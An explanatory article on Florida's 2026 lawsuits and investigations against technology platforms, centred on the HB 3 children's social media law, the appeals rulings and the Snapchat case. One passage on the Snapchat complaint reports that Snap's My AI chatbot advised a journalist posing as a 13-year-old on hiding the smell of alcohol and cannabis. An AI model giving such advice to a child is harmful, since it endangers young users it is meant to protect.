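# Florida's 2026 legal campaign against technology platforms

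## The attorney general's powers and the cases in outline

In Florida's 2026 legal campaign against technology platforms, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued or investigated companies including Snap, Roblox, TikTok, Meta, Discord and OpenAI, mostly over harm to children. Three of the main events came in October 2026. On 7 October Uthmeier asked a state court to make Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, verify users' ages and curb features that Florida calls addictive, according to Law360's *Florida AG Seeks To Force Meta To Curb Addictive Features*. WFTV's *Florida AG seeks to ban users under 14 from Meta platforms* (2026) reported that the order he wants would also bar children under 14 from both platforms. On 14 October a federal appeals court allowed Florida to enforce HB 3, a 2024 state law that bars under-14s from accounts on certain social media platforms and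 requires parental consent at 14 and 15. The next day Uthmeier sued Discord, a messaging service popular with video game players, over what Rohrer's *Florida AG Uthmeier files suit against discord* (2026) described as a failure to do enough to protect minors from sexual predators.

The "campaign" is a set of separate lawsuits, each with its own complaint and timetable, and a ruling in one does not decide another. The October appeal ruling binds federal trial judges in Florida, but Florida state judges, who will hear several of these cases, may treat it only as persuasive. Most of Florida's allegations about the companies remain untested in court.

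### The office

Before becoming attorney general, Uthmeier was chief of staff to Governor Ron DeSantis. In January 2025, DeSantis appointed Ashley Moody, then attorney general, to the US Senate seat that Marco Rubio had given up to become secretary of state. To serve out Moody's term, DeSantis picked Uthmeier, who took office in February 2025.

A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer. Consumer investigations usually begin with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence. Discord received one on 18 March 2026, with documents due by 9 April, according to The Capitolist's *Florida opens civil investigation into Discord over child safety concerns* (2026). The state sued seven months later. The same process took longer for Roblox, a gaming platform with many child users. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *News Releases* for spring 2025 include a first subpoena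 to the company on 16 April, and the state sued that December. A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing, and some never lead to a case.

Florida's attorney general can also pursue criminal cases through the Office of Statewide Prosecution, which is part of his department. Under section 16.56 of the Florida Statutes, *Office of Statewide Prosecution* (2024), he appoints its head from at least three candidates nominated by a commission and may remove that person before the four-year term ends. The office can prosecute only the crimes on a statutory list, which includes murder, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children by computer. Normally the crime must also involve two or more of Florida's judicial circuits, the state's trial court districts. But a listed crime "facilitated by or connected to the use of the Internet" counts as occurring in every circuit, so this requirement hardly limits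 cases against online platforms.

Uthmeier has used criminal investigative powers against technology companies at least twice. He issued criminal subpoenas to Roblox in October 2025. In April 2026 he opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over a shooting at Florida State University (SiliconANGLE, *Florida attorney general issues subpoenas in ChatGPT probe over FSU shooting*, 2026). He did so twelve days after Axios' *Florida AG launches investigation into OpenAI* (2026) reported his first inquiry into the company. A criminal investigation is not a charge, and this one is separate from the civil suit that Florida later filed.

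### The legal tools

The civil cases rely mainly on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), the state's general consumer protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive conduct in trade. In a case about children, the state typically argues that a company told parents its product was safe when it knew, or should have known, that it was not. The state therefore has to prove that the company's own statements or practices were unfair or deceptive, and harm to a child is not enough by itself.

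Section 501.207 of the Florida Statutes, *Remedies of enforcing authority* (2023), lets the attorney general ask a court under FDUTPA to declare a practice unlawful, to forbid it by injunction, or to award damages on behalf of consumers. Before seeking a declaration or damages, he must determine in writing that the action serves the public interest, but the section does not require this for an injunction. The judge may also freeze assets, reasonably restrict a defendant's future activities, or order a company dissolved. An injunction applies throughout Florida unless the order provides otherwise.

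The section also has limits that favour defendants. The state generally must sue within four years of a violation or two years of the last payment in the transaction, whichever is later. A company that broke the law through an honest error, despite reasonable procedures to prevent it, owes at most what it unjustly gained.

FDUTPA also carries civil penalties, which go to the state and not to the people harmed. Section 501.2075 of the Florida Statutes, *Civil penalty* (2023), sets the maximum at $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is "wilful" even if the company only should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The section does not settle how to count violations, which greatly affects the total. If a court treated a misleading safety page as a single violation, the penalty would be trivial for a large company. If it found one violation for each of 100,000 affected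 users, the maximum would be $1 billion.

Under HB 3, a platform can be liable for the account itself, even if it deceived no one. In its complaint against Snap, the maker of Snapchat, Florida accuses the company of defying HB 3 and, separately, of misleading parents about the app's risks, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Takes Legal Action Against Snapchat*.

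Public nuisance, an older idea, is a claim that a defendant's conduct unreasonably harms the public at large, and the state may ask a court to stop that conduct. Florida's nuisance statute, section 60.05 of the Florida Statutes, *Abatement of nuisances* (2023), dates from 1917 and refers to buildings, grounds, booths and tents. The attorney general may sue under it in the state's name, and a judge may grant a temporary injunction without requiring the state to post a bond. The injunction may not stop lawful business that does not contribute to the nuisance. The section also requires written warnings before an application for a temporary injunction, normally one giving the defendant 10 days to end the nuisance and a second giving 15 more. If the court finds that the state had no reasonable ground to sue and rules for the defendant, the state pays the defendant's legal fees.

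This language fits apps awkwardly. A state can also plead public nuisance under common law, which judges have developed case by case. A common-law claim does not depend on a physical site. Either way, the state must persuade a judge that running an online service can legally count as a nuisance.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed a duty. Unlike deception, it does not require a company to have said anything false. According to McConvey's *Florida Attorney General sues Discord, claims messaging site is 'public nuisance'* (2026), Florida pleads negligence, deceptive practices and public nuisance together against Discord. If one claim fails, the others may survive.

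### Orders before trial, and the choice of court

Lawsuits of this size can take years, so a judge's orders in the meantime matter a great deal. A temporary injunction is a Florida court's order, issued before trial, to do or stop doing something. The judge considers whether the state is likely to win, whether waiting would cause irreparable harm, whether an ordinary remedy such as money would be enough, and whether the order would serve the public interest. Uthmeier has asked for an injunction against OpenAI that would stop it from building new AI models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT, as Stan reported in *Stop calling it safe* (2026). The order would give Florida much of what it wants before trial.

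Federal courts call the same kind of order a preliminary injunction. Two technology trade associations, NetChoice and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), had obtained one blocking enforcement of HB 3. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, overturned it, as Law360 reported in *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*. The vote was 3-0, according to Action News Jax's *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law* (2026). The judges held that the law would *likely* survive a full challenge, but they did not make a final ruling that it is constitutional.

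Companies also contest whether a case belongs in state or federal court. A defendant can move a case from state court to federal court (removal), and the federal judge can send it back (remand). Federal courts hear many disputes because the two sides are citizens of different states, but a state is not a citizen for that purpose. A company that Florida sues under Florida law therefore usually needs another ground for removal, most often that the claims depend on federal law.

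Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. By mid-July the case was before Judge Aileen Cannon in the federal court at Fort Pierce, and Florida was asking for its return to Highlands County, as Breckenridge reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September a judge sent the case back to state court, according to Dickerson in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for the temporary injunction on 28 September, as WLRN reported in *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026).

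Section 230, a federal law from 1996, is one of two recurring defences when states sue online platforms. It generally protects online services from liability as publishers of what their users post. States try to get around it by suing over what the company itself did, such as its safety promises or product design.

The First Amendment restricts laws and court orders that burden speech, and platforms argue that limits on accounts or features burden their speech and their users'. When a law burdens speech regardless of the speech's content, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must serve an important government interest and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

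### The cases, April 2025 to November 2026

The table lists the cases in order of their main filing or ruling. Florida is the plaintiff in all of them except the dispute over HB 3, where the trade associations sued to block the law. The Straits Times reported in *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026) that NetChoice was weighing its options after the appeal ruling. The Roblox entry is based on *Attorney General James Uthmeier Sues Roblox for Misrepresenting Platform's Safety* (2025), from the Florida Attorney General's Office. On 5 November, WORLD's *Florida receives court win in battle against Meta* (2026) reported a later success for the state in the Meta case. Florida is also suing TikTok under HB 3.

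| Date | Company or parties, and court | Main claims or issue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April 2025 | Snap | Accounts that break HB 3; misleading parents about Snapchat's risks | No judgment reported |
| 11 December 2025 | Roblox; Eighth Judicial Circuit (state) | Deceiving parents about safety; failing to protect children from adult content and predators | No judgment reported |
| 1 June 2026 | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman; Tenth Judicial Circuit, Highlands County (state) | Deceptive practices and harm to Floridians | Back in state court since September; temporary injunction requested 28 September |
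| 7 October 2026 (motion) | Meta; state court | Request for age verification, a ban on under-14s and curbs on addictive features | WORLD reported a court win for Florida on 5 November |
| 14 October 2026 (ruling) | NetChoice and CCIA against Florida; Eleventh Circuit (federal) | Whether HB 3 violates the First Amendment | Florida may enforce the law; The Straits Times reported NetChoice considering its next step |
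| 15 October 2026 | Discord | Negligence, deceptive practices and public nuisance | No judgment reported |

These suits are a small part of what the office does. Of the 20 announcements in the *News Releases* of the Florida Attorney General's Office from 30 April to 1 June 2026, 16 concerned arrests, criminal charges, convictions or sentences, and only one, the suit against OpenAI, targeted a technology company. Uthmeier has also taken smaller steps against other technology firms, mostly in 2025. The first two below appear in the office's *News Releases* for that autumn, and the others in The Capitolist's *Uthmeier expands probes over cybersecurity, data privacy*.

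- Roku, the maker of television streaming devices: an enforcement action on 14 October 2025 by the Office of Parental Rights, a unit that Uthmeier had set up that April.
- Microsoft: a public call on 4 November 2025 to end what Uthmeier described as anti-Christian discrimination, which was a demand and not a lawsuit.
- TP-Link, a maker of Wi-Fi routers: a FDUTPA subpoena about its security claims, manufacturing and handling of data.
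- Lorex, a seller of home security cameras: a subpoena about privacy and its ties to the Chinese manufacturer Dahua.
- Contec, a Chinese maker of patient monitors, and its US reseller Epsimed: subpoenas in mid-2025 over an alleged "backdoor" and the sending of patient data to China.

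## The 2024 law on children's accounts and the October 2026 ruling

Unlike FDUTPA and the nuisance statute, HB 3 specifically covers social media. When Governor DeSantis signed it in 2024, it was one of the most restrictive US laws on children's social media use, according to The Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026). It regulates who may hold an account but not what users post. NetChoice and CCIA have fought it in federal court since before it took effect.

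### Which platforms the law covers

A platform falls under HB 3 only if it meets four conditions, which Judge Branch (2025), in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier*, listed when the associations' case reached the Eleventh Circuit:

- Users can upload content or view other users' content or activity.
- At least 10% of the platform's daily users under 16 spend an average of two hours a day or more on it.
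- Algorithms analyse data about users to select content for them.
- The platform has at least one addictive feature, such as infinite scrolling or auto-play video.

The law excludes services used only for email or direct messaging, as long as only the sender and recipients see the messages. Its definition of a covered platform does not mention chatbots, so whether a chatbot is covered depends on the same four conditions.

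The 10% in the usage condition is a share of young users, not of all users. Suppose a video app has 3 million daily users, of whom 200,000 are under 16. Over the past 12 months, 24,000 of these children averaged two and a half hours a day on the app, and the other 176,000 averaged 20 minutes. The heavy users make up 12% of the under-16s, so the app meets the condition, even though they are only 0.8% of its whole audience and the average child spends about 36 minutes a day on it. With 18,000 heavy users, the share would be 9%, and HB 3 would not apply. For newer platforms, the calculation uses the previous month instead of the previous year.

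### What a covered platform must do

HB 3 bars children under 14 from holding accounts on covered platforms, even with a parent's consent. Platforms must refuse new accounts and close existing ones, including any they already classify, for targeting content or advertising, as probably belonging to a child under 14. Account holders have 90 days to dispute a closure. The same rules apply to 14- and 15-year-olds unless a parent consents, and HB 3 does not restrict accounts held by anyone 16 or older. Reports sometimes get these ages wrong. *A federal appeals court upholds Florida's social media law* (Rohrer, 2026) gives the ages for parental permission as 15 and 16, and even Branch's opinion refers at one point to children "under 13" where the statute draws the line at 14.

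Account holders under 16 and their parents can also ask the platform to close an account. After closing the account, the platform must permanently delete the personal information connected with it. The trade associations did not challenge the right to closure on request, so their lawsuit never put that part of HB 3 on hold.

If a court blocks the law's parental-consent rule, the complete ban extends to 14- and 15-year-olds. A partial win for the platforms could therefore prevent these teenagers from having accounts even with a parent's consent.

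HB 3 treats a knowing or reckless violation as an unfair and deceptive trade practice. The attorney general's department can seek up to $50,000 per violation, five times the usual maximum under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, plus legal costs. If a platform's knowing or reckless violations form a consistent pattern, the department can also seek punitive damages. A minor who held an account can separately sue for up to $10,000.

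Platforms often do not know a user's real age, so the definition of recklessness matters. Under the department's rules, a platform is at fault if it had reason to suspect that a user was a child and failed to carry out reasonable age verification. It has a defence if it checked every user's age by a reasonable method and the check showed that the user in question was not a child, unless it later learned otherwise. A platform may use any commercially reasonable method, an anonymous check by an independent US company, or a method that governments or businesses regularly use to verify age and identity.

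On a strict reading, this defence rewards platforms for checking all their users but does not require it. Still, a penalty of $50,000 for each violation gives companies a strong reason to check everyone, including adults, and much of the privacy dispute stems from that incentive.

### From dismissal to injunction

The associations sued in October 2024, according to MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*. Mark Walker, a federal judge in Tallahassee, held a hearing in February 2025 and soon afterwards refused the injunction and dismissed the complaint without deciding the First Amendment question. He found that the associations had not shown they were likely to have standing, which requires a plaintiff to face some injury from what it challenges. A trade association normally meets this requirement by identifying a member that the law would affect.

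The associations quickly filed an amended complaint and a new motion. This time the two sides gathered some evidence, including sworn testimony from three of the associations' witnesses. Before Walker ruled, Florida sued Snap in state court under HB 3. The state argued that he should not decide the federal case because of *Younger v. Harris*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision that bars federal courts from interfering in some pending state proceedings. Walker rejected that argument because the federal case had already involved hearings, orders and the exchange of evidence before the state sued Snap.

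On 3 June 2025, the date NetChoice gives, Walker granted the injunction. He now found that the associations had standing and were likely to win under the First Amendment. His order barred the attorney general from enforcing the account ban and the consent rule against any platform, including companies that belonged to neither association. Later that month the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* that federal courts lack authority to issue such "universal" injunctions. As Branch later noted, Walker's order would therefore have had to be narrowed even if Florida had lost its appeal.

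Florida appealed. In an August 2025 brief, the Florida Attorney General (2025) described HB 3 as a consumer protection law that limits children's exposure to addictive design, and objected that Walker had let trade associations assert the rights of children. The State of Utah (2025) filed a supporting brief with 26 other states and the District of Columbia. Seven civil liberties and internet groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Wikimedia Foundation, opposed Florida in the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2025).

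### The stay of November 2025

Florida also asked the Eleventh Circuit for a stay so that it could enforce HB 3 during the appeal. Courts deciding such requests consider how likely the applicant is to win, whether the applicant would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would substantially harm others, and where the public interest lies. On 25 November 2025 the court granted the stay, two to one. Branch wrote the opinion, Judge Lagoa joined her, and Judge Rosenbaum dissented.

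The majority agreed with Walker that the associations had standing, that HB 3 burdens speech, and that the law is probably content-neutral, meaning that it applies whatever the speech is about. It also agreed that he was right not to step aside. It disagreed with him on whether HB 3 restricts more speech than it needs to.

That disagreement largely determined how Branch and Rosenbaum weighed the other factors. Branch wrote that a state suffers irreparable harm when a court stops it from enforcing its laws, and that the platforms' compliance costs did not outweigh that harm. Rosenbaum replied that a state has no legitimate interest in enforcing an unconstitutional law, while even a brief loss of First Amendment rights causes irreparable injury.

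In *Restricting Minors' Access to Social Media*, Calvert (2026) described the ruling as finding that the law "likely" satisfies the First Amendment. The associations soon asked for a faster hearing of the full appeal, a request CCIA (2025) announced on 3 December. The court decided the appeal ten months later.

### The ruling of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 a three-judge panel unanimously vacated, or cancelled, Walker's injunction. Judge Kevin Newsom, whom President Trump appointed, wrote the opinion. The Straits Times does not name the two judges who joined him. Newsom had not sat on the panel that granted the stay.

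The October ruling had limited immediate practical effect because the stay had already let Florida enforce the law for almost eleven months. But the stay applied only during the appeal, while the ruling decided the appeal and removed the injunction. The same day, the court sent Florida's suit against Snap back to state court.

Newsom's conclusions match those in the stay opinion. In passages quoted by The Free Speech Center, the panel held that HB 3 implicates the First Amendment but "likely does so in a content-neutral manner", and that the law would likely survive a full challenge because it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The panel stressed that HB 3 reaches few platforms, only those "determined to induce heavy use by children" that also use algorithms and an addictive feature. Branch had relied on the same limits. The main difference is that no judge dissented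 in 2026.

### Does the law burden speech?

Florida argued that HB 3 regulates contracts, not speech. The state said that governments have long limited the contracts children can make, and that any effect on speech comes from the platforms' choices to use addictive features and to require accounts.

None of the judges accepted this. Ordinary economic rules, such as a tax that all businesses pay, can make publishing more expensive without raising a First Amendment problem. Branch reasoned that HB 3 is different because it singles out places where people speak and determines who may take part. She added that the law burdens adults' speech as well as children's, although Walker had not based his injunction on adults' speech.

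Rosenbaum thought the law restricts speech directly. People join a platform to reach an audience they may not find elsewhere, so in her view banning them from joining prohibits one way of speaking. She also thought the law interferes with the platforms' editorial choices. One company may welcome pseudonyms so that users will talk frankly about religion or politics, while another may ask for identification so that it can moderate more closely. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 decision, the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as the platform's own expression.

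### Is it neutral about content?

Florida's prospects depended heavily on whether the law was content-neutral. Courts apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its subject or message. They presume the law unconstitutional, and the state must prove that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts apply only intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law.

The associations argued that HB 3 targets "social" speech. Disney+ and Hulu have some of the same features as YouTube, such as auto-play, but HB 3 does not cover them because their users do not upload content or view one another's. The associations said the state would have covered streaming services too if its concern were the features.

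Branch answered that social interaction is a form of expression, not a subject, because people can discuss anything on social media, as Walker himself had observed. She compared HB 3 to a town's ban on portable signs, which her court had treated as content-neutral, although it blocked that ban for other reasons. She also reasoned that HB 3 does not favour Disney's message, because a child without an account would lose access to a Disney programme on a covered platform just as they would to anything else there that requires an account. Leaving out streaming services may make the law incomplete, but she did not think it showed hostility to any topic.

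Rosenbaum replied that a legislature can restrict a subject without naming it, by describing the kind of service where people discuss it. She read the requirement that users be able to upload or view one another's content as a stand-in for "public, interactive, user-to-user social speech". She also rejected the comparison with signs. A ban on portable signs closes off one medium, whereas a child without an account cannot post, comment, like or send direct messages on any covered platform.

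The 2026 panel sided with Branch. Newsom wrote that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected by HB3", The Straits Times reported. His comparison answers the charge that Florida favours certain viewpoints, since Truth Social is Trump's own network. It does not quite answer Rosenbaum's objection, which was about social speech as a category, regardless of the speakers' politics.

HB 3's wording mattered a great deal to the ruling. Federal trial judges had blocked social media laws in Arkansas, California, Georgia, Mississippi, Ohio, Texas and Utah. In each case, according to Branch, the judge found the restrictions content-based and applied strict scrutiny. Mississippi's law, for example, refers to harmful material and to content that promotes self-harm or bullying. HB 3 has no such language and makes no exceptions for news, sport or entertainment. Florida's victory may therefore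 offer limited help to states whose laws single out particular kinds of content.

### Does it restrict too much speech?

Walker and the appeals judges agreed that protecting children can be the important interest that intermediate scrutiny requires. They disagreed about how much speech HB 3 restricts in pursuing it. The state does not have to choose the least restrictive method, and Branch thought Walker had demanded too close a fit between the law and its goal.

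The closest precedent Walker cited was *Packingham v. North Carolina*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. Branch considered that law far broader than HB 3. Under HB 3, children can still use platforms without addictive features, and can see some social media without an account or through a parent's account. Walker also cited cases on children's speech rights, including *Tinker*, about pupils who wore black armbands to protest against the Vietnam War, and *Brown*, about violent video games. Branch wrote that in those cases the government had objected to the ideas or images themselves.

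Walker and Branch also read the statute differently. Walker thought that if a platform had addictive features for adults, children could not hold accounts on it, even if the company built them a version without those features. Branch read HB 3 as not applying to a version that has none of them. That reading would let companies keep younger users without violating the law, but only if the version for those users had none of the listed features, including push notifications and displayed counts of likes, since any one is enough to meet that part of the definition.

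Walker also objected to the usage test, because a teenager who spends two hours a day on a platform may simply have a lot to say or read there, and because the law could cover a platform one year and not the next. If the invented video app's heavy users fell from 24,000 to 18,000, HB 3 would no longer cover it. Branch thought this a strength, because the law would then reach only platforms that are currently a concern. Branch also thought legislators should decide whether the threshold is one, two or three hours.

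#### Parents' choices

Walker thought Florida should have relied on parents. He wrote that they can already use controls on phones, home networks and apps, and that the state could run an education campaign if too few of them do. Branch replied that Florida had acted because it found that parental controls were not working, and that the state could reasonably conclude that more information or another tool for parents would achieve less than limits on accounts.

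Rosenbaum proposed that Florida go further than a campaign and require companies to make time limits and other parental controls available on devices or networks, leaving families to decide whether to use them. Under HB 3, a mother cannot keep her 13-year-old's Facebook account open, even if she approves of it and supervises it herself. Even for 14- and 15-year-olds, Rosenbaum argued, the state imposes its own ban first and then lets parents lift it. She took the point from Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion in *Brown*, in which he warned that similar reasoning would let a state require parental consent before a teenager could attend a political rally or a church.

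Branch distinguished *Brown* because that case concerned a content-based law subject to strict scrutiny. The distinction is sound on the legal test, and it is why Florida did not have to choose the least restrictive option. But it does not explain why a parent who has considered the risks should have no say when a child is 13. The majority left that judgment to the legislature.

#### Adults' privacy

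A platform may have to check adults too in order to find the children among its users. NetChoice calls HB 3 an "ID-for-Speech" law and warns that the information collected could attract hackers. Rosenbaum expected platforms to ask for government identification or details such as names and addresses, which would make it hard to speak anonymously. She also noted that the department's rules refer to "all who access" a platform, which might include people outside Florida.

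Branch relied on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages. The Court had treated age checks as a modest burden on adults and approved methods such as government identification. Rosenbaum considered the case a poor guide. She wrote that states have a recognised power to keep sexually explicit material from children, but that HB 3 limits users' access to every kind of speech, including political and religious speech.

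Rosenbaum was also concerned about what the state itself might learn. During an investigation under HB 3, the attorney general's department may share information with other government bodies for official purposes, and she found no clear requirement to destroy it afterwards. She asked what would prevent Florida from identifying an international student who had criticised the Trump administration and passing the name to immigration authorities. The example was hypothetical, and she cited no case of it happening. Branch's opinion does not answer her concern about sharing records, so it remains one of the less tested parts of the dispute.

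#### Would it reduce addictive use?

Rosenbaum doubted that HB 3 would do much about the problem it was meant to solve. Someone who visits a platform without logging in may still see auto-play videos, live streams and counts of likes. In her view, only push notifications and some of the personalised selection of content would reliably disappear. If a parent consents, a 14-year-old gets all the features. She argued that a state that truly considered them dangerous would not allow them whenever a parent agreed.

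Branch first answered that the experience is different without an account, and that the attorney general had offered evidence that platforms use personal data to make their addictive features more effective. She also held that a law does not fail intermediate scrutiny merely because it addresses only part of a problem. Her first answer depends on facts a trial could examine, such as how much less time children spend on a platform once they lose their accounts.

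### The evidence of addiction

Florida argues that the features listed in HB 3 are addictive to children and keep them online longer than is healthy. At the injunction stage, Walker accepted that the state could offer this as a reason for the law, which was enough to show a purpose unrelated to the content of speech. That did not settle whether the claim is true, and no judge has yet found after a trial that the features cause addiction in children.

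Branch went somewhat further, writing that the state had "demonstrated" that children are particularly susceptible to "potentially addictive features". Her opinion cites a 1989 Supreme Court decision for the general principle that the state has a compelling interest in children's physical and psychological well-being, but it cites no scientific study to support the claim about susceptibility. For more specific facts, she pointed to the attorney general's evidence on the use of personal data and Florida's finding that parents were not using existing controls. Rosenbaum accepted that reducing compulsive use might be an important aim, but called the features only "allegedly addictive".

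In a 2026 passage quoted by The Free Speech Center, the panel described Florida's interest as "protecting minors from social media addiction". But HB 3 measures heavy use, which is not the same as addiction. It counts a 15-year-old who spends two hours a day editing and sharing videos the same as one who wants to stop scrolling and cannot.

### The Georgia ruling of 15 October

The day after the Florida ruling, the Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge to a similar Georgia law, SB 351. Newsom again wrote the opinion, and Judges Robert Luck and Gerald Tjoflat joined him, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). SB 351 requires covered platforms to verify all users' ages and to obtain parental consent for accounts held by anyone under 16. It also limits the personal data they can use to advertise to under-16s. Unlike HB 3, it lets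 parents consent to accounts for children under 14.

NetChoice lost mainly because it had not supplied enough information. It had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole and not just the way the state applies it to one company. To win, it had to show that a substantial number of the law's applications were unconstitutional when weighed against its legitimate ones. NetChoice named members such as Meta, Reddit, Snap and YouTube, but it did not even list all the members SB 351 covers, so the court could not weigh the law's applications. Newsom recalled that in *Moody* the Supreme Court had faulted his own court for looking only at a law's most obvious applications.

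Both October rulings help the states. The court concluded that Florida's age limits are likely constitutional, but it reached no such conclusion about Georgia's account rules, so a challenger with better evidence could contest them again. The Georgia decision also makes it harder to challenge a whole law, because a trade association will need to describe the full range of services affected and what people do on them.

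Newsom's panel rejected two further objections to SB 351. The trial judge had found the law's phrase "commercially reasonable" too vague as a standard for age verification, but NetChoice had not made that argument in its complaint, and the panel held that a court may not grant relief on a claim nobody brought. NetChoice had also argued that Section 230 overrides the advertising limits. The panel disagreed, as Reason reported, because those limits concern what platforms themselves do with personal data and do not make them liable for other people's posts.

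### What remains open in the Florida case

The October ruling decided only that Florida is likely to succeed on the First Amendment question, so the case now returns to the federal court in Tallahassee. The associations could still bring new evidence there about how HB 3 works in practice, such as what age checks require of adults or whether platforms offer children versions without the listed features. They would have to overcome an opinion in which the appeals court accepted that HB 3 burdens speech but sided with the state on content neutrality and on how much speech the law restricts.

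The associations' complaint also alleges that HB 3 is unconstitutionally vague and that federal law overrides it, but they did not ask for an injunction on either ground, so neither claim was part of the appeal. The Georgia ruling does not settle the vagueness claim, even though Florida's rules use the same words, "commercially reasonable", because NetChoice had not raised the argument in Georgia that the associations make in Florida. In October 2025, a trial court allowed a claim that HB 3 undercuts federal privacy law to continue, according to CCIA (2025). The associations had already asked for judgment without a trial in a motion that CCIA (2025) published in September 2025. If they win on either claim, HB 3 could be limited or defeated even if the First Amendment ruling stands.

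They could also ask the full Eleventh Circuit to rehear the appeal, or take it to the Supreme Court. In its statement after the ruling, reported by The Straits Times, NetChoice did not commit to either. A party normally has 90 days from an appeals court's judgment to petition the Supreme Court, so the deadline for the Florida ruling is 12 January 2027.

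## The suits against Snapchat and TikTok under the 2024 law

In its suits against Snap and TikTok, Florida accuses both companies of giving accounts to children whom HB 3 bars, and of violating FDUTPA by misleading parents about what children would find in the apps. The trade associations' case is about whether the state may enforce HB 3 at all. Most of the facts below come from Florida's complaints, and no trial has tested them.

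### The accounts on Snapchat

Florida filed the Snap case in Santa Rosa County, in the western Panhandle, on 21 April 2025 and announced it the next day. The state must first show that HB 3 covers Snapchat, which depends partly on how long under-16s spend in the app, and outsiders cannot easily check that figure. According to the complaint, *Office of the Attorney General v. Snap Inc* (2025), a Snap executive had already made this easier by stating in a sworn declaration in federal court that Snap is "likely covered by the law".

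Florida says Snapchat has four of HB 3's five addictive features, all except live-streaming. Several of its feeds scroll endlessly, videos play automatically, and push notifications arrive day and night. The fourth feature is displayed counts of reactions or shares, for which Florida cites repost counts on videos, a public "Snapscore" that rises with use, and Snapstreaks. A Snapstreak begins when two users have sent each other at least one photo or video a day for more than three days. A fire emoji and a running count of days then appear beside their chat, and Snapchat warns them when the streak is about to end. Users can pay to restore a lost streak.

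Florida calls Snapstreaks perhaps the most problematic of these metrics, but they fit HB 3's wording least well. The law refers to how many times other users have reacted to content or shared it, while a streak counts consecutive days of exchanges. This mismatch may not affect whether the law covers Snapchat, since a platform needs only one of the listed features.

Florida alleges that Snap serves users it knows are under 14 and does not seek parental consent for those it knows are 14 or 15. Before the state sued, an investigator in the attorney general's office opened an account with a 13-year-old's birth date. The complaint does not date this test, but if it took place after HB 3 took effect in January 2025, the account is an example of what the law forbids.

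### What Snap told parents

Florida's deception claim depends heavily on app store labels. Apple asked developers how much profanity, sexual content, drug use and other mature material their apps contained. For each category, developers chose "none", "infrequent/mild" or "frequent/intense". Apple's system then suggested an age rating, which developers could raise but not lower. Snap chose "infrequent/mild" for all four categories and took a 12+ rating, one level below 17+. Snapchat was rated "T for Teen" in Google's and Microsoft's stores.

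Using the 13-year-old's account, the investigator found videos with heavy swearing, footage of a naked dancer in a strip club, posts alluding to suicide, and offers of cannabis vapes and magic mushroom chocolate. One seller's post included the area code for part of southwestern Florida.

Florida challenges several of Snap's other safety claims. Snap told parents that location sharing is off by default and that teenagers can never share their location with strangers. Florida calls this misleading because teenagers add people they have never met as "friends", who can then see them on the app's map. Snap also promoted its Family Center as a way for parents to help teenagers use the app safely. The Florida Attorney General's Office says that only 0.3% of parents with teenagers on Snapchat had set it up, and that it let parents see their child's contacts but not set time limits.

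The complaint also covers My AI, a chatbot that Snap opened to all users in April 2023. Snap said it had programmed the chatbot to avoid harmful answers. Soon after the launch, the chatbot advised a *Washington Post* columnist posing as a 13-year-old on how to hide the smell of alcohol and cannabis. That was one columnist's test of an early version, but Florida also alleges that Snap knows the chatbot still sometimes gives dangerous advice.

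The complaint says that Snap received 288,956 reports about self-harm and suicide in the first half of 2024 and acted on 0.1% of them, which is about 289. Florida separately says that Snap's own systems found only 289 such cases in the same period, so both figures may describe the same cases. The low rate of action also does not show how many of the reports were justified.

### Seventeen months over the choice of court

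Snap moved the case to the federal district court that covers Tallahassee in May 2025. Law360's *Office of the Attorney General State of Florida v. Snap Inc* (2025) dates the federal docket to 21 May. Later that month, Snap asked Judge Walker to pause the suit until he had ruled in the trade associations' case, or else to dismiss the suit, according to CBS News' *Snap Inc. asks judge to pause or dismiss Florida lawsuit*. Its lawyers included Christopher Kise, a former solicitor general of Florida. They argued that requiring parental consent for social media "abridges First Amendment rights", according to WUSF's *Snapchat snaps back on Florida's 2024 law* (2025).

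To stay in federal court, Snap relied on a law that lets people and companies acting for federal officers move state cases there. Snap distributes public health messages for the Food and Drug Administration, including warnings to teenagers about vaping, and runs advertisements for the Department of Homeland Security. On 13 August 2025 Walker accepted the argument and refused to return the case to state court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). He acknowledged that these relationships might not, at first glance, seem like the kind the law is meant to protect.

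Federal agencies had asked Snap to reach Floridians aged 13 to 17, partly through auto-play advertisements that users cannot skip. In a passage quoted in Biometric Update's *Federal judge denies Florida bid to force age assurance on Snapchat*, Walker reasoned that Snap could not fully carry out those requests if it removed the younger teenagers' accounts or stopped using auto-play video.

The same day, Walker refused Florida's request for a temporary injunction that would have made Snap obey HB 3 before trial. He had already found in June that the law was likely unconstitutional, so he concluded the state was unlikely to win. Florida appealed within a week, according to the Ocala Gazette's *State appeals in Snapchat fight* (2025).

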